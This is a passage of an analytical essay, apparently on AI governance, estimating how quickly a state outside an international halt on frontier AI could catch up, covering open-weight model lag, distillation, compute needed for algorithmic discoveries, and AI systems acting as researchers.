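The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows two more comparisons. In Epoch AI's data, an updated R1 from May 2025 matched Anthropic's three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the training compute. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5. It scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute, but the compute figure for GPT-5 is also speculative.

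Training compute for these open-weight models hardly grew in the meantime. Between May 2025 and January 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI all released open-weight models trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the best score among them rose from 142 to 148. Each score is uncertain by several points, but a rise of that size on nearly constant compute has to come mostly from better methods and data. How much of that improvement a state could make on its own depends on how much of it these companies found for themselves.

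### Months behind

Analysts usually express a new open-weight model's distance from the frontier as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The lag depends heavily on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, the model had only just matched GPT-4, which was over a year old by then.

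Several groups have published estimates of the lag since late 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains, partly with private tasks, and repeated the exercise two months later for GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a later figure for the same skills. Raschka uses an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, unlike the index that spoiled Scher's and Shah's forecasts.

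| Published | Measured by | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, ECI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January, ECI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
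| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |

The choice of benchmark explains a lot of the spread. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI found it close to GPT-5.5 on the familiar science test GPQA Diamond, scoring 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may be spurious, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

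I don't think these figures clearly show a widening gap. Epoch AI's average went from three months to four, or from 7 index points to 8, which is well within the noise. In cyber skills, AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025, so its 4 to 7 months was an improvement for the open models. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of that range.

The reasons to expect the lag to grow are stronger than the evidence that it has grown. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models in July. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that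 the United States had tightened the rules under which Chinese companies rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and that American companies were getting better at stopping others from copying their models' outputs. It forecast a lag of up to nine months, but this is a trade-press estimate.

Compute can't fully explain the lag. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet Raschka puts Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released in December 2026, 175 days behind. That is almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. These comparisons leave out models that the leaders have trained but not released, so they understate the true gap.

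### Inventing and copying

Ho distinguishes three ways for a compute-poor company to get more from its compute. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. He judges each by whether it helps compute-poor companies more than compute-rich ones.

That test suits a race, but once a coalition has halted, even equal gains make it easier for outsiders to catch up. The test for a halt should be whether the method would still be available after the leaders stopped.

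Companies behind the leaders can, at least in principle, invent better methods themselves. DeepSeek has invented important ones, including a more compact way to store text a model has already processed and a way to train by trial and error with less compute. Ho thinks scarcity can even help. A company short of compute has a strong reason to look for savings, and it can risk trying an untested method because a failed small run wastes much less compute than a failed large one.

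Ho still doubts that developers with less compute invent faster. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute, and reasoning models. Ho concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute to find, but he thinks it is significant that compute-rich companies found them. A shortage of compute can also limit what a developer does with its ideas. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) describes a Chinese laboratory that was working on techniques similar to those in OpenAI's video generator Sora at around the time Sora came out, but had only enough compute to apply them to videos a few seconds long.

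Copying the leaders has a better record. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy, but it initially released only an outline of the design. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute. After o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, and Ho has heard informally that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement.

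These cases suggest that much of the value lies in learning that something works. OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1, but every competitor learned from the announcement that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first did.

Even so, Ho doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. A company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep working during that time. Developers with more compute also learn from those with less, especially when the latter publish everything. Economists who study such spillovers have found that a 10% increase in research by other firms in related technologies raises a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. The benefit is real but modest, and he admits that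 market value is hard to compare with compute.

People also carry methods with them, and so far most researchers have stayed with the leaders, who pay more. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She puts pay at leading Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. Ho compares only junior researchers, adjusts for purchasing power and finds that American pay is about twice as high.

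### Learning from a stronger model

The remaining way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original, narrower sense, the model learns from all the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to possible outputs, but an outsider who buys access usually sees only the finished text. An early success was DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of BERT, the model it was distilled from. Epoch AI notes that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

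More recent numbers come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train existing Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
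| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matches the teacher on any of the tests, and smaller students fall further behind. The gap also varies widely between tests. The smallest student still solves 84% of the problems in MATH, but it does only somewhat better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options. Ho estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but the compute needed for a given GPQA Diamond score only several-fold.

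Training the student model on the teacher's outputs takes very little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do this in a day and a half, and the total is less than a hundredth of the treaty's ceiling for further training.

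But others had already done most of the computation. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the larger Qwen2.5 model discussed earlier, that training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Distillation itself takes little compute, but it requires a base model and a teacher that each took a lot to train. A state can therefore use this method with little compute of its own only if it can download both models.

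Distillation seems to save less compute across a broad set of capabilities than it does in mathematics. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation because other improvements contributed to the result. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks and often fail to recall facts. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

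How much Chinese companies rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. If MiniMax made 10 million exchanges with Claude, as alleged, and each ran to 10,000 tokens, it could have collected 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as the models distilled from R1 learned from. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tests are consistent with it. Those results are weak evidence, since a company that trained its model without copying anyone could also have neglected hacking. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

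### What would stop at a halt

The lag figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that a country like China would probably take less than a year to match the best public model that existed when a halt began. Most of the distillation and copying this requires could continue after the leaders had stopped. Once the country caught up, it would have no better public model to learn from.

A model trained only to imitate a stronger model can't learn to do what the stronger model can't. To go further, a developer has to let the model learn by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass a test. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho cites, says that strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale training of this kind. Companies with little compute therefore have to build the practice tasks and run the training themselves,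 even now, when they can query better models every day.

Distillation also saves compute only once per teacher model. If it cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third, it is worth one year of progress at the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, and less than five months at Scher's later estimate of 20-fold. While the leaders keep releasing better models, followers can get the saving again from each one, and it becomes part of the trend that researchers measure. After a halt, a non-party state could get the saving from the last teacher, but would have no newer one to distill.

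The leaders would also stop showing outsiders what is possible. AlphaFold 2 and o1 were imitated quickly, but only after someone else had shown that they worked. A state trying to go beyond the last public model would have to choose among many plausible ideas without knowing whether any of them worked, and run the failed experiments itself. Even with all the help available today, the compute-poor companies in these comparisons have stayed behind the frontier. This is the main reason to think a coalition could slow outsiders a great deal just by stopping.

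Post-training would be particularly difficult. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projects that it will use 55% by late 2026. Much of it depends on the private, specialised data mentioned earlier. China's industry for making such data is at a very early stage, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories still buy a lot of it. A small state might not be able to buy it during a halt.

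### What a state would keep

On the other hand, a state would have far more to build on when a halt began than any latecomer to nuclear weapons did. The best open-weight model it could start from in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such models can already do harm without further research. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

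A state outside the agreement would also have public datasets and the research literature, including DeepSeek's detailed accounts of its own methods. Anyone who had saved the outputs of closed models could keep training on them, and outsiders could collect more if the coalition kept selling access to its existing models. Because R1's weights are public, a state can also use R1 to generate as many training examples as its chips allow, without permission.

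Researchers might matter most, because they know things that companies never published, including which ideas failed. Qian says American companies attract them with abundant compute, closeness to the frontier and pay. A halt would take away the first two, since party states would restrict research as well as training. Scientists who could no longer legally continue years of work at home would have a new reason to move, and rich states outside the agreement could match the pay. The draft treaty would forbid party states to help outsiders. Past emigration offers little guide to how many researchers would leave, because governments have never shut down the leading edge of this field.

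Leaders may also have left ideas unfinished. They drop methods that work moderately well when something better comes along, and they have little reason to save compute when they can buy more chips. An outsider might find large savings in these unfinished ideas without a discovery as big as reasoning models. That would explain how the open-weight companies gained six index points in eight months on nearly constant compute. But those companies were also copying and perhaps distilling throughout, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

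### Why China is a generous stand-in

Nearly all of this evidence comes from China, and the coalition MIRI has in mind would include China. The states left outside would have far fewer resources. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 2,000 times as many as the thousand-chip state in the earlier examples. Its companies have also rented chips abroad and can learn from each other and from the Americans.

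Chinese AI companies also draw on a large pool of people. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing share of them stay to work there. The individual companies are fairly small, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek could choose its staff from a very large field, so its example doesn't show that a country with few AI researchers could build a similar company.

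The hardware for a single training run is less of an obstacle, as the earlier figures for a thousand H100s showed. In 2024, the Chinese startup 01.AI reportedly trained Yi-Lightning with only a couple of thousand chips and $3 million. The model tied with the original GPT-4o on a leaderboard of user ratings, though Hampton cautions that details are scarce and that one ranking can mislead. These figures also cover only the successful run. Although MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read everything the leaders publish and query their models, they still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

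## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes compute

How badly a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back a compute-poor state depends on how much compute researchers need to discover an improvement. It also depends on how much compute the improvement saves in a training run of the size the state can run.

An algorithm can take little compute to discover even if getting the most from it takes a lot. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from experiments at Google in 2017 that a single H100 chip could repeat in little more than a day. Yet its advantage over the design it replaced seems to grow with the size of the training run, so the companies with the most compute gained the most from it.

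### The cost of 36 discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), by a researcher at MIRI, gives the first systematic estimate. It catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, estimated the training compute of every model in the paper's experiments, and added up the results. Where a paper named its chips, he also calculated their combined speed.

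Computing speed matters separately from the total number of operations because some methods need many chips at once, but only briefly. For example, researchers can test a new way of dividing a network among hundreds of chips by running a few steps of training, but they need hundreds of chips to do so. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop. Eight of those nine compute exactly the same result more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns.

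The costs of the other 27 differ by a factor of almost 200,000. The times in this selection assume the 40% rate used earlier.

| Improvement | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer (2022) | 6 × 10^20 | 3 | 1 day | 26 minutes |
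| Tensor parallelism, which splits a network across chips (2019) | 7 × 10^22 | 65 | 4 months | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how to divide compute between model size and data (2022) | 1.1 × 10^23 | unknown | 6 months | 3 days |
| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's compact way to store processed text (2024) | 1.6 × 10^23 | unknown | 9 months | 5 days |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead (2024) | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown | 2 years | 11 days |

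Barnett then counted how many of the 36 improvements researchers could still have made under a cap on compute. A cap at GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed roughly half of them, as would a cap at the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that states under American export controls probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

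The experiments behind the whole catalogue add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A thousand H100s could repeat all of them in six weeks, while sixteen would need more than seven years. If discovery took no more compute than this, it would be a serious obstacle for a hidden cluster of sixteen chips but not for a state with a thousand.

The compute needed to find an improvement is rising, however. Excluding nine improvements that took almost no compute, the FLOP per improvement grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, too little for cheaper chips to account for the growth. All eight improvements from 2024 took more compute than training GPT-2 did. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand H100s doing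 nothing else could test about twelve such improvements a year.

These trends may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. Teams with more hardware used more FLOP, and Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. The 2024 improvement that took the least compute to develop supports his view. It is a DeepSeek method for sharing work evenly among the parts of a network, and sixteen H100s could repeat the experiments behind it in five days.

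### What a list of successes leaves out

The catalogue includes only ideas that worked, and only the experiments that their inventors published. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. If a team has to try twenty ideas for every one that succeeds, and each trial uses the same amount of compute, the six weeks on a thousand H100s become almost two and a half years. Twenty is an arbitrary number, because companies don't publish their failure rates. Many of the papers also didn't test their idea at large scale, and anyone who did so later needed more compute.

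Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. Besides final runs, the research budget also paid for synthetic data and basic research, according to Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu AI. OpenAI's total compute budget has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

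A company with 100,000 H100s could repeat every experiment behind the catalogue in half a day, so the published experiments are a tiny part of what a leading company runs in a year.

A discovery may not need that much compute, because companies spend some of it guarding against failed runs. Before a company starts a final run, it does what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which check that the planned methods work together. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly run. A state whose largest run takes a thousand chips would lose less if that run failed, so it has less need for them. Companies in a race will also pay for experiments that bring a result forward by only a few weeks.

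The finding about eight H100s is weaker than the one about GPT-2, because the papers give the hardware for only 23 of the 36 improvements. Twelve of the remaining 13 took more compute than GPT-2, so the hardware count leaves out most of the compute-heavy work. Only 12 of the 36 improvements clearly fit under both caps.

Half the improvements may also not account for half the gain, and Barnett leaves measuring the size of each gain to future work. Nine of the 36 improvements are ways to spread training across many chips, and eight of those nine fit under the GPT-2 cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of this kind of work only keeps chips busy as clusters grow. A state with a small cluster would have little use for it.

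On the other hand, the improvements under both caps include the Transformer, which probably contributed more than all the others combined, so researchers limited to small experiments could have achieved far more than half of the total gain. But a state outside the agreement already has the Transformer and would need another discovery of that importance. One example from 2017 that took little compute doesn't show that the next will also take little.

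### Researchers in place of chips

A state with few chips could try to compensate with more researchers, who could choose and design experiments more carefully and learn more from each result. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how much a company shifts from one to the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping.

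Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, in which σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight on compute:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose compute and staff have equal weight, and a research group loses 99% of its compute but keeps all of its staff. Its research effort falls to about 35% of the original level if the elasticity is 2.58, and to 2% if it is 0.5.

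Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee. In their basic model, this change reflects companies substituting compute for researchers, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

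Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers because the largest models kept growing. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

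The data are too limited to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that experiments used more compute than final training runs, perhaps because the press report counted trial runs as training.

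The fixed ratio weakens the second model most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fit. If the companies had never changed the size of their staff, the equation would have given an elasticity of zero however prices changed.

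Even if experiments have to be close to full size, a state outside the agreement only needs to test near the size of the largest run it plans, not the largest anyone has done. If it plans to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, it does not need to test its methods at 10^27. If it devotes the same share of its compute to research as a leading company, it can therefore run as many experiments close to its own full size as the company can run close to the company's. The question is then how much a run of 10^25 FLOP can gain from better methods.

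### Two lines on a graph

A graph can show how much compute a better training method saves. Capability runs up the side and training compute along the bottom, with each step a tenfold increase. Models built with an old method lie on a rising line. Models built with a better method lie on a second line to the left, because they reach each level of capability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines is the saving.

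An algorithmic improvement may give the same efficiency gain at every scale, or it may be scale-dependent, with a gain that grows with the size of the training run. A small state would save much less from a scale-dependent improvement than large companies would, even if it knew exactly how the method worked. In the state's smaller training runs, the new method might save little compute or even need more than the old one.

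*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, measured such lines by training small Transformers and small LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) on web text. In the first version of the paper, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the lines to 10^23 FLOP and including some smaller improvements gave a total gain of more than 20,000 times.

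The revised paper gives 7.9 and 29 for the two measured gains. In its fitted lines, the Transformer's advantage is multiplied by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. If some future method's advantage grew at the same rate, the factor by which it reduced the compute needed would be about six times as large for a company training with 10^27 FLOP as for a state training with 10^25.

The gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data also depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for this division, and in 2022 the Chinchilla team at DeepMind showed that the rules made models too large and gave them too little data. Correcting the rules saved almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor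 of 3.7. They attribute 88% of the gains they can account for at that size, measured logarithmically, to this correction and the switch to the Transformer together.

The smaller changes they tested added little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay that draws on the first version, points out that several later refinements of the Transformer would have given a 3.5-fold saving if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.3-fold saving. According to the essay, better algorithms raised efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, mostly from the one-off switch to the Transformer.

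In the revised paper, the efficiency of ever larger modern models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The second figure is constant because nobody has made a further discovery and the models have only grown. A state that already has the Transformer but can't enlarge its training runs gets none of the apparent yearly progress.

### How far to trust the steeper line

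In the first version, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the Transformer runs no more than 10^18, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extending the lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation. Over that distance, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the figure.

The revised paper stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where it estimates a total gain of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.2 million when they didn't. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

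Their account may even understate how much depends on scale. It gives mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token, a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies the gain grew with compute.

It explains the recent fall in compute requirements less well. Nearly all the models in those comparisons were already Transformers, yet small new models matched large ones that were a year or two old. A method that helps mainly in large training runs is a poor explanation for success in small ones. Ho's suspicion that better data caused most of the fall fits those cases better.

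Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer data and newer model recipes in small training runs. They took a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a state could use the data without the recipe. The combined gain grew about 1.6-fold a year.

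This is encouraging for a state with little compute, since one H100 can do a run of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours. But the gain may not last in larger runs. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. The test scores also came from ten fairly easy benchmarks. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

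### Whether small experiments reveal large gains

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) tried to sort algorithmic improvements by whether they need a lot of compute to work well. They call an improvement compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They classified methods from the literature and tested some of them on small versions of GPT-2. The main test model had about 165 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full GPT-2.

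Three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold saving in the small model: FlashAttention, a method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and a method for representing the positions of words. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse, but their results matched the baseline as the models grew.

Equal performance is consistent with a large benefit at greater scale but doesn't demonstrate one. The large estimates come from published results. For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original translation experiments, in which the basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP as an older system did with 7.7 × 10^19.

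Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes from this work that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. He also thinks the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The MIT results broadly agree with his claim about payoff. But Barnett's catalogue contradicts his claim about discovery in the case of the Transformer, which took eight chips of a 2016 design. The Transformer was also well ahead at 10^15 FLOP in the MIT experiments, so researchers didn't need a large run to see that it was better.

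Tom Davidson, a critic of the XLab argument, thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He observes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments are frontier-sized. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This may well be true, but the objection is much more serious for a cluster of sixteen H100s than for a state with a thousand, which could run experiments of that size.

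Small experiments can mislead, as they did with the OpenAI scaling rules that DeepMind's Chinchilla team later corrected. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of OpenAI's test models and partly to procedural choices, such as using the same warm-up period for every model. More careful small experiments might have avoided some of it. DeepMind's correction took about 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could deliver in three days.

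Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. A new method has to beat an old one that many people have spent years tuning. Forethought argues that if the new method's advantage grows with compute, a large test can reveal it even when the implementation is poor, whereas noticing it in a small test takes a researcher with good judgement. Some methods might look worse than the old one in every experiment that a state with little compute can run. We can't tell from the catalogue how many such methods there are, because it covers only methods that somebody noticed.

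Neither Barnett nor XLab examined post-training. Forethought says reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably works badly below a certain scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. But a state that starts from a good open-weight model already has one that succeeds sometimes. Its problem is getting enough compute for a large model to attempt many tasks repeatedly.

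### AI systems as the researchers

A state short of researchers could also use open-weight models to do the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) describes several possible bottlenecks. Running the models, testing their ideas in experiments and training a better model all take compute. If the models can do only part of the research, people still have to do the rest, and running more copies helps less and less.

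Running the models might be the part that takes the least compute. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. An AI researcher writing 50 tokens a second without stopping would use about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP a year, or 1% of what an H100 delivers at the earlier rate. It would also read a great deal, and chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Even if the true compute requirement is ten times higher, a hundred H100s could keep a thousand of these AI researchers working around the clock.

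Running a large model takes a minimum number of chips because the model has to fit in their memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so a copy takes about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a copy needs at least nine of them. One copy can serve many AI researchers at once, but it would leave a hidden cluster of sixteen chips with at most seven for experiments.

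Experiments take much more compute than running the AI researchers. The experiments behind DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention took as much compute as running 130 of these researchers for a year, even at the higher figure for compute per researcher. A thousand AI researchers could easily propose more experiments than a thousand chips could run.

The elasticity therefore matters even more when AI systems do the research than when people do. If research labour can replace experiments as easily as Whitfill and Wu's basic model implies, open-weight models could make up for many of the missing chips. If the near-frontier model is right, the extra AI researchers would mostly wait for experiment results. Both estimates come from human research, since they assume that AI contributed nothing before 2025. Tadepalli's more recent model doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the experiment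 bottleneck, though Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

Automated researchers would help a compute-poor state most where a test takes little compute and gives a clear result. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in datasets look like something automated researchers could find just by training on different versions and comparing the results. At 10^19 FLOP a run, sixteen H100s could do 20,000 such comparisons a year if the automated researchers ran on another machine.

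Someone would still have to judge which of the 20,000 results would hold in a larger run, and the only sure way to find out is to do one. The AI researchers would also be no better than the best open-weight model. If a halt came before such models could do useful research, a small state would have to rely on its own scientists until it had trained a better model. If the halt came afterwards, even a country with few AI scientists of its own would have plenty of research labour, and the chips for experiments would probably be the tighter limit.

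## Sudden breakthroughs, and how low the requirement could fall

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the treaty's threefold figure, Ho and colleagues used an equation that assumes efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. They say it can't give reliable information about short periods or single innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more uneven, with long periods of small refinements and a few changes of design. One such change could give a state outside the agreement the equivalent of several years of average progress.

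### What single advances were worth

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a term to their equation that lets Transformers predict text better than other networks of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Comparing 103 Transformers with 127 other models, they found that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to do equally well (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

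Other measurements give much larger gains. An earlier study cited by Ho and colleagues found that a Transformer matched a 2014 English-to-French translation system with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their small experiments to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and get a factor of 352, which would be over five years of progress at threefold a year. The equation gives only 6.6 at a similar scale. These two estimates for the Transformer, the field's best-studied breakthrough, differ about fiftyfold, mainly because Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain grows steeply with scale, while under the equation it hardly grows.

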